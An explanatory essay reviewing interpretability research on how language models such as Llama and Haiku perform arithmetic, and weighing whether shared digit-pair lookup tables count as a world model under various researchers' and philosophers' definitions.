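A calendar question is still a short question about two numbers. Naganna and colleagues compared symbolic sums, Python programs and stories, which look less alike. For each format, using only problems that the model solved, they ranked neurons in the second half of Llama-3-8B by how much replacing a neuron's activity at the final token changed the answer. They then compared the three lists.

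For all four operations, the overlap peaked when the lists contained about 50 to 100 neurons per layer, then fell as they grew longer. The most important neurons are therefore more widely shared than those further down the lists, which are increasingly specific to one format. If the lists mostly contained neurons that are useful for everything, we would expect the overlap to grow steadily with their length.

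Naganna and colleagues also tested the shared neurons by replacing the activity of all other neurons in the later MLPs with average values. About 100 to 500 neurons per layer were enough to restore nearly normal performance in addition and subtraction, while multiplication and division recovered more gradually. Removing only the shared neurons quickly damaged performance, but removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. The attention heads and earlier layers worked normally throughout, so the results concern what happens after the model has read the problem and brought the numbers together.

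The formats differ most in multiplication. Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest of the three models, solved 21% of 2,520 multiplications written in symbols and 73% when they were written as code. This gap may not mean that code has its own machinery. In Llama-3-8B, which has a smaller gap of the same kind, the patching that repaired nearly all failed additions and subtractions also repaired 80% to 85% of failed symbolic multiplications. For division, copying from word problems repaired about 90% of failures. Copying from code gave less consistent results, which worsened when the researchers copied more neurons.

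To test whether the shared neurons do the same job in each format, Naganna and colleagues labelled each one separately in each format, using the families of heuristics from Nikankin and colleagues. A neuron can have several labels, such as one for the range of the result and another for its remainder. In Llama-3-8B, 53.9% of the neurons for addition had exactly the same labels in all three formats. The figures for subtraction, multiplication and division were between 20% and 25%, so the average over the four operations was 30.6%.

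This agreement is far above chance, which would be about 5% for addition and 1% to 2% for the other operations. The exact-match figure may also be too strict, because a neuron counts as changed even if it just passes the 60% threshold for a label in code and just misses it in symbols. A looser measure, the average overlap between a neuron's labels in two formats, was 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1.

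The comparison is too lenient in another respect, because the families are broad. A neuron that promotes results between 100 and 150 in code and between 300 and 350 in word problems would have the same "result range" label in both. Only 594 of the 784 shared neurons for addition received any label, and the percentages appear to describe only those. Naganna and colleagues conclude that arithmetic is "largely form-invariant at the neuron level". Their evidence that the model uses the same neurons across forms is stronger than their evidence that each neuron has the same function in each form.

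The more serious doubt, raised earlier, is that the copied activity may already contain the answer. The neuron labels give this some support. About 79% of the labels for symbolic addition in Llama-3-8B describe the result, such as its range, remainder or digits, and the rest describe the operands. The share describing the result is similar for code (81%) and word problems (75%). Some of these neurons may only help turn a finished result into the right output token. Every format would then need them, even if the model calculated the result differently in each one.

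In all three formats, a simple classifier could identify the correct answer more than half the time from layer 19 onwards. The analysis of neurons covered layer 16 to the end, so it included layers where the answer could often already be identified. Copying activity only in layers 16 to 18 would better test whether the formats share the calculation itself.

However, a label about the result doesn't prove that a neuron acts after the model has found the answer. A neuron can use rough information about the operands to promote results between 150 and 180, as in the mechanism Nikankin and colleagues describe. The balance of labels also varies by model. In Llama-3.2-1B, 56% of labels for symbolic addition and 44% for word problems are about the result, so the printer comparison fits that model less well.

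Naganna and colleagues designed a *mismatched* control that could help show what the neurons carry, in which the copied activity comes from a successful run with different numbers. Suppose the model has failed on 36+59 and the researchers copy activity from a correct run on 21+17. If the neurons carry the answer, the model should produce 38. If they carry something more general, such as a signal to add, it might recover 95. But the written results give no number for this condition. The control with random neurons shows only that the choice of neurons matters, not what those neurons carry.

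The calendar experiments partly avoid this problem. When activity copied from "six months after August" makes a plain sum produce 14, that activity cannot contain only the finished answer, which is February. The 28 neurons are also in the layer where the model appears to combine its inputs. Feucht and colleagues' study is therefore the stronger evidence for a shared calculation, although it covers a narrower range of text.

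### Where the sharing stops

The sharing looks much less complete in the earlier stage, when the model brings the operands together. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) looked for the least communication between tokens that still lets Llama-3-8B do arithmetic. Normally, every token can receive information from earlier tokens in every layer. The researchers removed most of these connections and checked whether the model still got the answer.

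In the first 15 of the 32 layers, they replaced each token's activity with an average over many problems of the same form that had the same token in the same place. A token for 36 could still represent the number 36 and its role in a sum, but not any information about the other number. In the next two layers, the final token could read from all the others. The rest of the calculation had to take place at the final token, without further input from the others.

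This reduced model solved 99.5% of the three-number additions that the full model got right. Only a few attention heads in the two connecting layers seemed necessary. Removing 59 of the 64 heads there left accuracy at about 95%. Three of the heads examined each attended mainly to a different operand.

The same reduced model worked for some ways of writing an addition and failed completely for others. In the table, the last column counts only problems that the full model solved:

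| How the addition appears | Full model | Reduced model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Symbols, "A + B =" | 96.2% | 85.4% |
| "The sum of A and B is" | 100% | 100% |
| "What is the sum of A and B?" | 99.9% | 100% |
| "If you add A to B, you will get" | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Story about John's and Jane's cookies | 99.8% | 0.5% |
| Short Python program | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The reduced model can handle plain English as long as the sentence states the operation. It lacks something needed for the story and the program, and Mamidanna and colleagues suggest that these require additional components for understanding the story or the code. In the program, for instance, the model may need to connect the variable "a" with 36 before it reaches "a + b", but tokens in the reduced model can't exchange that information.

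Naganna and colleagues found shared neurons for symbols, stories and code in the same model, which seems to conflict with this result. However, Mamidanna and colleagues restricted the early layers and the connections between tokens, both of which the other study left intact. Both results make sense if different formats reach the same late neurons by different routes. There is a hint of this in the calendar study too. In weekday questions, the offset reaches the final token at about layer 15, but the starting day seems to arrive only at layer 18, just before the shared neurons combine the two. In plain sums, layers 15 and 16 are enough to bring in all the numbers.

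No one has yet tested this explanation by tracing the operands of a story or program to the shared neurons. The failure in the table comes from only one story and one program for each operation, so it may partly depend on the wording. The method also requires every number to be a single token, which excludes model families such as Qwen and Gemma that split numbers into digits.

Older work on a Gemma model suggests that the machinery might not be shared even across plain sums. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) examined two-operand arithmetic in Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, and reported substantially different computations for closely related problems. As the operands gained digits, the model seemed to use one method over some range of lengths and then switch sharply to another. The paper presents this evidence as preliminary. Longer numbers also take up more tokens,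 so some of the change could be in how the model gathers the digits.

If such switches also occur in larger models, a neuron that helps with 36+59 might play no part in 1,436+2,359, although both are plain sums of numbers ending in the same two digits. The experiments on Llama cannot rule this out because they only used numbers below 1,000.

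## What must an internal structure do to count as a world model?

If Haiku does use one set of digit-pair entries for sums, citations and tables of measurements, whether those entries belong to a world model depends on what "world model" means. Researchers define the term differently enough to reach opposite conclusions about the same lookup table. Some definitions concern what a network's internal activity contains, while others concern how the network behaves or what someone could work out by using its internal structure.

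### A state that the network computes and uses

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives the most exact definition, using the example of a robot vacuum cleaner. The *world* is a real living room, and the *data* are camera images of it. A network turns each image into internal activity and then into an *output*, the commands for the motors. The candidate *model* is a simplified picture that someone looking at the room could draw, a floor plan with the robot's position marked on it. The network contains the model if a simple function can read that position from the internal activity.

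In symbols, the world $W$, the data $X$, the internal activity $Z$ and the output $Y$ form a chain,

$$W \xrightarrow{\ \alpha\ } X \xrightarrow{\ f_1\ } Z \xrightarrow{\ f_2\ } Y,$$

where $\alpha$ is the process of observation and $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the earlier and later parts of the network. A world model $M$ comes with two more functions. One, $\varphi$, simplifies the world itself, and the other, $g$, reads the internal activity. Both routes from the world to the model must agree:

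$$\varphi(w) = g(f_1(\alpha(w))).$$

Both functions must be simple, because a sufficiently complicated $g$ could produce the agreement by itself. For $g$, "simple" usually means linear, so that it only adds up weighted activity. For $\varphi$, it can mean easy for a person to describe. The agreement need only be approximate.

For two-digit sums, $W$ is the set of all pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, and $\alpha$ writes each pair as a prompt such as "36+59=". Let $Z$ be the activity at the equals sign after the table entries have contributed, and let $M$ be the last digit of the sum. Then $\varphi$ is "add the numbers and keep the last digit", and $g$ reads the features for each possible last digit, such as "the sum ends in 5". The basic definition fits, at least for the traced circuit.

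This description doesn't mention the table, which is inside $f_1$ and could be replaced there by longhand addition. But Li and colleagues don't count every lookup table as a world model. They imagine a program that predicts the next tic-tac-toe board by looking up the whole sequence of moves, and they think it unhelpful to say that this program has a model of the game. Its table maps input directly to output, whereas a digit-pair entry produces an intermediate result that later parts of the network use.

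Li and colleagues add further conditions because a network can meet the basic definition for uninteresting reasons. A world model is *learned* only if no equally simple function could extract it from the data itself. For example, a linear function can recover a rough map of geography from counts of which words occur near each other, so recovering one the same way from a language model may reveal little about what the network computes.

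The last digit of a sum meets this condition. A linear function of the prompt only adds separate contributions from its digits, so the parallelogram constraint applies to it. It cannot score high for both 6+9 and 5+0, whose sums end in 5, and low for both 6+0 and 5+9, whose sums do not. The network must therefore have combined the two digits.

The size of the sum fails the condition because addition is linear. A linear function could add the values of 36 and 59 to get 95 directly from the prompt, without the magnitude path. Oddly, this means that the sum's last digit counts as learned, but the exact total doesn't when we treat it as a point on a scale.

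Whether the magnitude path meets the condition also depends on how we describe its content. Haiku's features for rough size detect ranges, such as "the sum is near 92." That is true of 30+62 and 62+30 but false of 30+30 and 62+62, so no linear score with a cut-off can detect it. The features therefore meet the condition if we describe them as a set of ranges, but not if we describe them as a measure of size.

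This test is also easier to pass than it looks, because the internal activity consists of thousands of numbers and there are only a hundred pairs of final digits. A linear function could probably recover the last digit of every sum from a few hundred neurons with random weights, provided that each neuron mixed information about both digits. Li and colleagues suggest comparing a network with a random one like this when the size of the data differs greatly from the size of the internal activity.

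A world model is *emergent* only if a simple function could not recover it from the output. This condition excludes cases where the task forces the network to represent something. For example, a network that reports the sentiment of a review must contain information about sentiment. The last digit of the sum is not emergent in any of the arithmetic examples, because it appears in the output. The 5 appears in 95 in the plain sum, in the year 1995 in the *Polymer* citation, in minute 45 in the astronomical table, and in the leading 35 in the table of costs.

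The representation of the sum may be emergent when the sum is only a step towards another answer, as in (4+5)*3, where the output is 27 and the 9 never appears. A test of this would have to vary the multiplier, because if it were always 3, anyone could recover the 9 from the 27. Even then, the output probabilities may contain a faint trace of the 9, because the features for 4+5 still promote it as the next token.

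Calendar questions are a clearer case, because Llama's internal activity shows whether its sum was 3 or 15, while the answer "March" fits both. But the neurons that Feucht and colleagues found for this task don't respond to pairs of final digits, so the best evidence for an emergent model of addition comes from a mechanism that doesn't look like a digit-pair table.

A world model must also be *causal*, meaning that it affects some aspect of the output in the way its content predicts. Li and colleagues give the example of a single neuron in a network that writes product reviews. Researchers made the reviews positive or negative by fixing the neuron's activity at different values. The swap that changed the *Polymer* citation from 1995 to 1998 is the same kind of evidence for the lookup table.

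A causal model is *complete* if it determines the whole output. A model that gives only the last digit is incomplete, because an answer ending in 5 could be 85, 95 or 105. If the nearest-number account is right, adding a good estimate of the answer's size would make the model complete. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone will find a complete world model inside ChatGPT, though they think it possible for narrow tasks such as modular addition.

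In general-purpose networks, they expect to find only *local* world models, which work for some inputs but not others. Input reuse enters the definition here because it affects how local a model is. A model of last digits that also works in citations covers more of the world than one that works only in plain sums, but that doesn't make it more of a model. Output reuse matters more, because the sum can be emergent only if the network goes on to use it.

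Under this definition, a network can also have both a world model and a bag of heuristics. Li and colleagues mention a small network, trained on transcripts of the board game Othello, that contains a readable representation of the board but also relies on brittle rules. They take an approximate fit as evidence of a world model that explains only part of what a network does. On this view, calling the digit table a shared heuristic would not rule out a world model.

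### The same total by different routes

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) proposed a test that needs only a network's predictions. The test applies when the world is a *finite automaton*, a system with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. In a street map, for example, the junctions are states and the turns are moves.

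The test builds on the Myhill–Nerode theorem from formal language theory. If two states differ, some sequence of moves is possible from one but not from the other. A network that has recovered the automaton should therefore allow the same continuations after any two sequences that reach the same state, which Vafa and colleagues call *compression*. It should also allow different continuations after sequences that reach different states, which they call *distinction*.

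The continuations may have to be long. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A program that chooses columns at random and keeps no record of the board makes a legal next move in more than 99% of positions. Only a continuation long enough to overfill a column shows that the program isn't tracking the board.

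To apply the test to addition, take the running total as the state, limited to totals below 1,000 so that the number of states is finite. The sums 36+59 and 40+55 reach the same state, and 36+58 reaches a different one:

| Continuation | After 36+59 | After 40+55 | After 36+58 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| =95 | true | true | false |
| =94 | false | false | true |
| +4=99 | true | true | false |
| +4=98 | false | false | true |

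A plus sign or an equals sign can follow any of the three, so checking only the next symbol would reveal no difference between them.

A memorised table of all 10,000 two-number sums would pass the rows with a single number after the equals sign but fail the others, because it has no entry for 36+59+4. The digit-pair table in Haiku's circuit does better in one respect, because entries for different pairs of digits feed the same "ends in 5" features, so 6+9 and 0+5 should lead to a common state. But to then add 4, the model would need to use that 5 as an input to another lookup, and the graph of a single two-number sum can't show whether it does.

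A model can also pass this test without keeping a running total. The reduced version of Llama-3-8B that Mamidanna and colleagues built adds three numbers well but combines them only at the final position. So a model could treat 36+59+4 and 40+55+4 alike without computing 95 when it reads the first two numbers. Under Li and colleagues' definition, it would have no model of the total at that point in the text, however good its continuations were.

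The test can also be stricter than ordinary accuracy. For the street maps, Vafa and colleagues counted a continuation as allowed if the model gave each step a probability above 1%. Under that rule, a model that answers 95 to both 36+59 and 40+55 would still fail if it gave 85 a 2% probability after one sum and almost none after the other. In their seating puzzles with three people, GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored 0.21 out of 1 for compression. The best compression score among the eight models tested was 0.53.

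A poor compression score doesn't always mean fragile behaviour. One of the Manhattan navigation models, trained on random walks through the streets, scored only 0.50 for compression but almost 1 for distinction. When the researchers forced a detour at 10% of its steps, all its routes remained valid, while the models trained on shortest routes kept at most 8% of theirs valid. A model of addition might likewise treat 36+59 and 40+55 slightly differently and still add reliably.

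This test gives more weight to reuse across notations than Li and colleagues' definition does, and less to reuse in citations. "Thirty-six plus fifty-nine" should reach the same state as "36+59", so the large drop in accuracy that de Varda and colleagues found for sums written in words counts as a failure of compression. A sum and a journal reference allow different continuations even if both require 6+9, so the test gives no reason to group them.

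Vafa and other researchers proposed another test in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They repeatedly train a model on small artificial sets of examples and examine how it extends each set to new cases. The model's tendency to extend examples in one way rather than another is called its *inductive bias*. A model that has learned a particular world model should favour functions that depend only on the states in that world.

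For addition, one could teach a model to label 36+59 "blue" and several other sums "red", then ask it to label 40+55 and 46+79. If the model groups sums by their totals, it should tend to label 40+55 "blue", since both sums total 95. If it relies mainly on the lookup-table entry for the final digits, it should instead tend to label 46+79 "blue", since that sum has the same final digits as 36+59 but a total of 125. This would test the two explanations more directly than counting shared neurons does.

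The published application was to planetary orbits. Still Water's blog post *AI Planetary World Model Error (Harvard/MIT)* reports that the models implied a different force law for each sample of data. If this is accurate, the models could extend each sample without applying one law to all of them, which resembles the shared heuristic picture on a much harder subject.

### Maps, orreries and simulators

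Li and colleagues leave actions and their effects for later work, but another tradition treats them as essential to a world model. World Labs' *Renderers, Simulators, Planners, and the Loop That Connects Them* (2026) traces the technical meaning of "world model" to a loop in which an agent acts, the state of the world changes, and the agent observes the result. In reinforcement learning, where systems learn by trial and reward, a world model predicts the next state from the current state and an action.

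The digit-pair table meets that standard, which requires only that predictions be correct, however they are produced. On a dial with positions 0 to 9, turning nine places from position 6 leads to position 5. The table gives the result of every turn from every position, so it predicts the dial perfectly, even if its hundred entries are unrelated.

Mitchell sets a higher standard in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, where she describes the world models behind human understanding as compressed, simulatable and causal. A table of a hundred entries is certainly compressed compared with 10,000 memorised sums, but not compared with the dial itself, which needs only the instruction "move on one place" and a count of how often to repeat it. The table also doesn't simulate the turn, since it goes from 6 to 5 without passing through 7, 8 and 9. Her causal requirement is harder to apply, because 6 and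 9 don't cause 15 in the way a push causes a ball to roll.

In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell compares the rules in the Othello network to Ptolemy's epicycles, the nested circles that ancient astronomers used to predict the planets' movements. She doubts that such rules could easily adapt to a larger board. The comparison suits the ranges in Haiku's magnitude path better than the digit-pair entries, which are exact. But the stored entries offer no way to rebuild the table for a number system with only eight digits, which someone who can count on from 6 could do.

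In *Language Models as World Models*, the computer scientist Jacob Andreas (2024) argues that being a model is a matter of degree, which depends on what questions people can answer with a structure and how much work they must add. We can use a map of the solar system to work out how much farther Saturn is from the Sun than Mercury is, without looking up a stored answer. An orrery, a mechanical model of the planets, can also show when they will next line up. Only a full physical simulation can show what would happen if Jupiter and Mars changed places. Mitchell, describing the same scale, places a static lookup table below the map and questions whether it should be called a model at all.

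The digit table's place on this scale depends on how the rest of the network uses it. A person can use a printed addition table to solve problems it doesn't list. To find which digit added to 6 gives a sum ending in 5, they look along the row for 6 until they reach a 5, then read the column heading. In a network, other components would have to do the reader's work, and the graph from Ameisen and colleagues shows them using the entries in only one direction, from the last digits of two numbers to the last digit of their sum.

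The complete circuit ranks higher than the table inside it because it answers thousands of sums without storing each one. Andreas values this kind of economy in a map. But the traced circuit answers only one kind of question. Andreas places language models in general somewhere between maps and orreries, and suspects that they mix surface bookkeeping with some deeper model building.

Andreas also discusses attempts to edit a model's knowledge, for example by making it treat Sundar Pichai as the chief executive of Apple instead of Google. Such an edit doesn't make everything else the model represents consistent with the change. He compares it to tearing out a piece of a map and pasting it somewhere else.

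Arithmetic makes this kind of inconsistency easy to see. Suppose someone changes the "6 and 9" entry to give 6 instead of 5 and leaves the others alone. Adding 6 and 9 first and then 8 now gives a final 4, because 6+8 ends in 4. Adding 9 and 8 first gives 7, and 6+7 ends in 3. The order of addition should not matter, so the table is now inconsistent. Separate entries would allow such an edit, but if one rule produced them all, changing that entry would change others too. The *Polymer* swap temporarily replaced one entry with another in a single document, so it couldn't show whether Haiku's entries are separate or produced by one rule.

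In a 2025 workshop paper, *Probing the Limits of Mathematical World Models in LLMs*, Kvinge, Coda and colleagues looked for this sort of structure directly. They treated addition and multiplication as operations that turn two elements of a set into a third, and examined how far language models capture the geometry of the set, simple properties of the two numbers, and the algebraic properties of the operation. They did not test whether the models gave correct answers.

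The models stored a good deal of information, such as which numbers divide the operands in a multiplication, and sometimes reproduced part of a known mathematical structure. But these representations tended to be local and not robust. A collection of partial tables would produce roughly this pattern, though so could a model that represents a small range of numbers coherently. Correct sums are not enough for a mathematical world model in this sense, because every correct addition table obeys the laws of algebra, however haphazardly a network stores it.

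*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) uses a related distinction from the philosopher of mind Nicholas Shea between two ways an internal state can carry information. The state can correlate with something because of a causal connection, as smoke does with fire. It can also belong to a structure whose parts are related to each other in the same way as the things they represent, as the points on a map are.

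A single "6 and 9" feature carries information in the first way, because it activates when those digits are present. The set of entries would count as a structure only if relations among the internal states matched relations among the digits. For example, the states for sums ending in 4, 5 and 6 might lie in that order, with each step between them corresponding to adding one. The circle for final digits in Llama suggests such an arrangement. The model must also use this order. Yetman illustrates this requirement with a map of Toronto that matches the streets but that its owner can use only to soak up spilled milk, not to navigate.

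### Lookup tables in philosophy

Philosophers have used lookup tables to argue about machine intelligence since at least 1981, when Ned Block imagined a machine that imitates his aunt Bertha's conversation by table lookup alone. Yetman cites this example, now known as "Blockhead", and John Searle's Chinese room as two famous thought experiments on whether a suitably programmed machine could be intelligent or understand language. In Searle's, a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by looking up replies. In both cases the behaviour looks right, and the doubt is about how the system produces it.

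A Blockhead for arithmetic would have one entry for every complete sum, or $10^{20}$ entries for two numbers of up to ten digits. A digit-pair entry can be reused because it applies to only part of a problem. An entry for the whole prompt "36+59=" couldn't be used for 46+79 or for a journal reference. Reuse is therefore good evidence that Haiku is not a Blockhead for addition, but this is a very weak test for a world model, because a shared heuristic would pass it too.

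Yetman asks whether language models work by representation or by table lookup with an element of chance. The paper offers four conditions that are together sufficient for an internal state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a part in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

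*Mutual information* makes the informational condition precise. For a state $R$ and a feature $z$,

$$I(R,z) = H(z) - H(z \mid R),$$

where $H(z)$ is the uncertainty about $z$ and $H(z \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains once we know $R$. Uncertainty is measured in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit. Suppose that all pairs of final digits are equally common. Then there is 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether a sum ends in 5. Knowing whether a perfect "6 and 9" entry is active, in either order, reduces this to 0.40 bits. An "ends in 5" feature that is always right would remove all of it. Any amount above zero is enough for the condition, so both features qualify, though the entry tells us much less about the sum.

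The interventions on Haiku show exploitation and mechanism, because changing the features changes the last digit of the answer in the expected direction. Robustness is harder to judge. Yetman uses the word for behaviour that survives small changes in conditions, and notes that heuristics can be robust in one environment and fragile in another. For example, a driver who always turns right may reach the school from anywhere in one town but get lost in the next. The rule "6 and 9 gives 5" works in a very wide range of conditions, but to be robust, the entry must also become active whenever those digits occur, including in unfamiliar text.

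If it does, Yetman's conditions imply that the model represents the last digit of the sum, but not that it represents addition. Yetman distinguishes between conforming to a rule and acting because of it, which requires representing the rule. For example, someone may jiggle a leg whenever they are anxious without following an instruction to do so. A network whose table has a hundred correct entries conforms to the rule for final digits whether or not it represents that rule.

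Yetman also explains why tables usually seem like the opposite of understanding. A multiplication table up to 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 12, while a system that represents numbers and has procedures for combining them should do better. Some critics reply that language models are more like *fuzzy* tables, which group inputs by shared features. For example, a fuzzy English–French table could translate the unfamiliar word "kitty" as *chaton* because it shares letter pairs with "kitten". Yetman answers that such groupings are themselves representations of the input.

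The "6 and 9" entry fits this description because it groups sums by their final digits. This sort of lookup depends on representing digits, so Haiku uses both representation and lookup. It is still unclear how the groups relate to each other.

One way to find out is to leave some cases out of training, as researchers did with the Othello network. They withheld a quarter of the possible games, and the network still made legal moves in almost every case when tested on the full range. Yetman takes this as strong evidence against a table of memorised sequences. For addition, one could train a model on sums that never pair a final 6 with a final 9, in either order. A model with a common rule could learn it from the other ninety-eight ordered pairs of final digits and apply it to the missing sums, while a model with separate entries would have had no chance to learn the missing one.

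### Which definitions admit the table

The table below gives the verdict for each definition, using only what the experiments on Haiku and Llama have established:

| Definition | Does the digit-pair table qualify? | What decides it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicting the next state from a state and an action | Yes | It gives the result of every turn of a ten-position dial |
| Li and colleagues, basic form | Yes | A simple function can read the last digit from the activity |
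| Li and colleagues, with "learned", "emergent" and "causal" | Only when the sum is a step to something else | A plain sum or a date already displays the digit |
| Vafa and colleagues | Not by itself | The whole model must treat equal totals alike in longer continuations |
| Yetman, on representation | It represents digits | Conforming to a rule doesn't require representing it |
| Andreas's scale | Below a map, though the full circuit ranks higher | The entries answer one kind of question in one direction |
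| Mitchell | No | Nothing in the traced circuit simulates adding |
| Structural representation | Unknown | It depends on relations among the entries |

The definitions that count the table as a world model mostly evaluate the lookup's output. Any mechanism that produced the same last digit at the same point would satisfy them, so they don't distinguish a hundred memorised facts from one rule. Mitchell's definition and the structural one depend on how the entries are organised, and unified arithmetic and the shared heuristic differ in that organisation. Two researchers using different definitions could therefore agree on every measurement of Haiku's circuit and still disagree about whether it contains a world model.

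That disagreement would be partly about what the term means, but it has practical consequences. If "world model" means a representation of the last digit that can be read from the network and affects its output, finding one lets us predict what happens when someone changes that digit inside the network. It gives no reason to expect the model to fill in a missing entry or keep its arithmetic consistent after an edit. We could expect those abilities only from a world model in the stricter sense, and the Haiku experiments have not tested for them.

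## Does wide reuse show a model of addition or a popular shortcut?

Suppose Haiku stores the fact that 6+9 ends in 5 in exactly one place and uses it in every kind of text. If someone changed that entry to 6, the model would answer 96 to 36+59, date volume 36 of *Polymer* to 1996 and predict that the astronomers' measuring period ends at minute 46. A person who misremembered 6+9 would make matching mistakes on a bill, a date and a timetable, and we would attribute them all to one false belief about addition. According to the argument from breadth, the same explanation fits the model, because a representation of addition could produce all three errors, unlike a habit of completing citations.

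### General thoughts and uniform beliefs

Two ideas from the philosophy of mind support the argument. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Gareth Evans proposed the *generality constraint*, which holds that anyone who can think that John is happy, and who knows what it is to be sad, must also be able to think that John is sad, because every thought about John draws on the same ability to think of him. In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made a related claim, which they called *systematicity*. They argued that people who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John" because both thoughts have the same parts in a different arrangement. In their view, the neural networks of the time did not explain this, since it was just as easy to build a network that could process only one of the two sentences.

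Someone who understands addition can apply 6+9 to anything countable and can also add any two numbers. A "6 and 9" entry that works for volumes, minutes and thousands of dollars looks reusable, but the citations and tables of measurements are evidence only of the first ability. A model could use 6+9 in every context and have no entry for 6+8. Even if it has all hundred single-digit entries, Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection still applies, because a network that stores them separately could just as easily have lacked one.

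*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes a more recent standard for when an internal state of a language model should count as a belief. Its four requirements are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, and a state can meet each to a greater or lesser degree. *Uniformity* means that the model represents truth in the same way in every domain, and that one method of reading it works for all of them. A direction that stood for "true" in geography and "false" in arithmetic would fail this requirement. *Use* means that the representation guides what the model does.

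Herrmann and Levinstein's standard tests whether a model treats sentences as true, so it applies to a table of sums only by analogy. The "6 and 9" entry does well on uniformity and use, the two requirements the argument from breadth relies on. That argument leaves out *coherence*, the requirement that beliefs fit together. A model that is confident in "Paris is in France" should doubt "Paris is not in France." Similarly, its answer to 6+9 should match its answer to 9+6 and be one more than its answer to 6+8. Any correct table has these properties, so we can tell whether something in the model maintains them only by changing an entry.

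### The expectation that training splits a concept

Sharing is informative only if a trained network might have failed to share. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, argue that networks often fail to share, and one of their examples is how to add numbers. Their *fractured entangled representation* hypothesis is that conventional training tends to split one concept into disconnected pieces that do the same job in different contexts (fracture) and to mix up abilities that should be independent (entanglement). They compare the result to a program full of copied and pasted code.

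Their explanation is about the order of learning. A child learns arithmetic before calculus, but a language model is trained on both at once. It needs some arithmetic to predict calculus texts before its general arithmetic is good enough to use, so it may develop a separate set of arithmetic shortcuts for calculus. If it did the same for physics, a better method of adding that it later learned for calculus would not carry over to physics, whereas the argument from breadth leads us to expect that it would.

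The main experiment compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour, so the picture shows everything the network does. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by repeatedly choosing parents from a screen of 15. The researchers trained the second by the conventional method, adjusting its weights until it reproduced the first network's picture. The pictures look identical, but in the bred network left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists, and changing a single weight can open or close the mouth while leaving a recognisable skull. In the trained network, symmetry appears only in the final layer, and changing any one weight distorts the picture. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the general point that two representations can agree in everything we observe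 and still behave differently when someone changes them.

There is much less evidence from language models. Kumar and colleagues told GPT-3 that they had 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers and asked how many things that made. It answered 9 in all three trials. With 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 in all three. They call this clear evidence that the model used different procedures for stationery and animals, but six answers seem too few to support that claim. A shared adder would also have failed if it had received a garbled input from the sentence about animals, as Llama does when it can solve a sum in code but not in symbols. They also report that GPT-4 gets such questions right for every kind of object and that its arithmetic seems to have become unified, though they allow that it may instead have separate procedures that cover more cases.

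The experiments on Llama are evidence against fracture between contexts, at least for small sums. If stories, code, calendars and plain sums each had their own arithmetic, silencing the same 28 neurons should not have damaged four tasks at once. But a concept can also fracture across operands, with one store for all contexts and no connection inside it between 6+9 and 6+8. Kumar and colleagues cite both the bag of heuristics and Haiku's method for 36+59 as signs of fracture, and both findings concern how a model divides up the numbers. Arithmetic in a language model could therefore be a shared heuristic, unified across contexts but fractured across operands.

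### Three objections and their replies

Sharing may only save space. A network has a limited number of weights, and a second copy of "6 and 9 gives 5" would use some of them without improving its predictions. Training might therefore merge the copies whether or not the entry is part of a model of addition. Someone who takes wide reuse as evidence of a model can reply that merging works only where the contexts need the same fact. A network that shares one entry between sums and citations has picked up something they have in common, which is a large part of having a concept.

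The reply is fair, but what sums and citations have in common here is the single fact about 6 and 9. How far this should move us towards unified arithmetic depends on how often training shares facts that have no connection to one another. Let $S$ be the finding that contexts share their entries, $U$ the hypothesis that one rule produces the entries, and $H$ the hypothesis that they are separate. The finding multiplies the odds of $U$ against $H$ by

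$$\frac{P(S \mid U)}{P(S \mid H)}.$$

Suppose, to use invented figures, that a model with a common rule would share its entries 90% of the time. If a model with separate entries would share them 80% of the time, because sharing saves space, then finding sharing raises the odds of a common rule by a factor of only 1.1. If it would share them only 20% of the time, because training tends to fracture representations, the factor is 4.5. Sharing is therefore stronger evidence of a common rule if the fractured-representation hypothesis, which predicts little sharing, is right. But as researchers find more shared machinery, that hypothesis becomes weaker, and each case of sharing tells us less about common structure. Naganna and colleagues found that the neurons shared between symbols, stories and code mostly fit the descriptions of heuristics. If those descriptions are right, training readily produces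 shared shortcuts, and the factor is probably nearer to 1.1.

The number of contexts that activate an entry depends partly on how many kinds of text happen to need it. Journal references need 6+9 because journals number their volumes, which is a fact about publishing rather than addition. A defender of the world-model view can answer that an entry that survives training on citations, accounts and code is unlikely to depend on an accident of any one of them. Similarly, a network that treated a ruler in a photograph as a sign of a malignant skin lesion would have had to drop that rule if trained on many collections of photographs.

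This rules out bad shortcuts, but it doesn't help with 6+9, because the entry is correct on both pictures. Even when many kinds of text need a signal, it can remain unclear what the signal represents. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined a method for detecting whether a model takes a sentence to be true. It was more than 80% accurate on a set of common facts, but only 40% to 60% accurate when they added negated sentences. The method had picked out something that coincided with truth across the original sentences, and they point out that many properties do this, such as being true and easy to check online. Adding more subjects would not have exposed the problem if every sentence had remained affirmative. Similarly, we learn little about what connects 6+9 to 6+8 from one more kind of document that needs 6+9.

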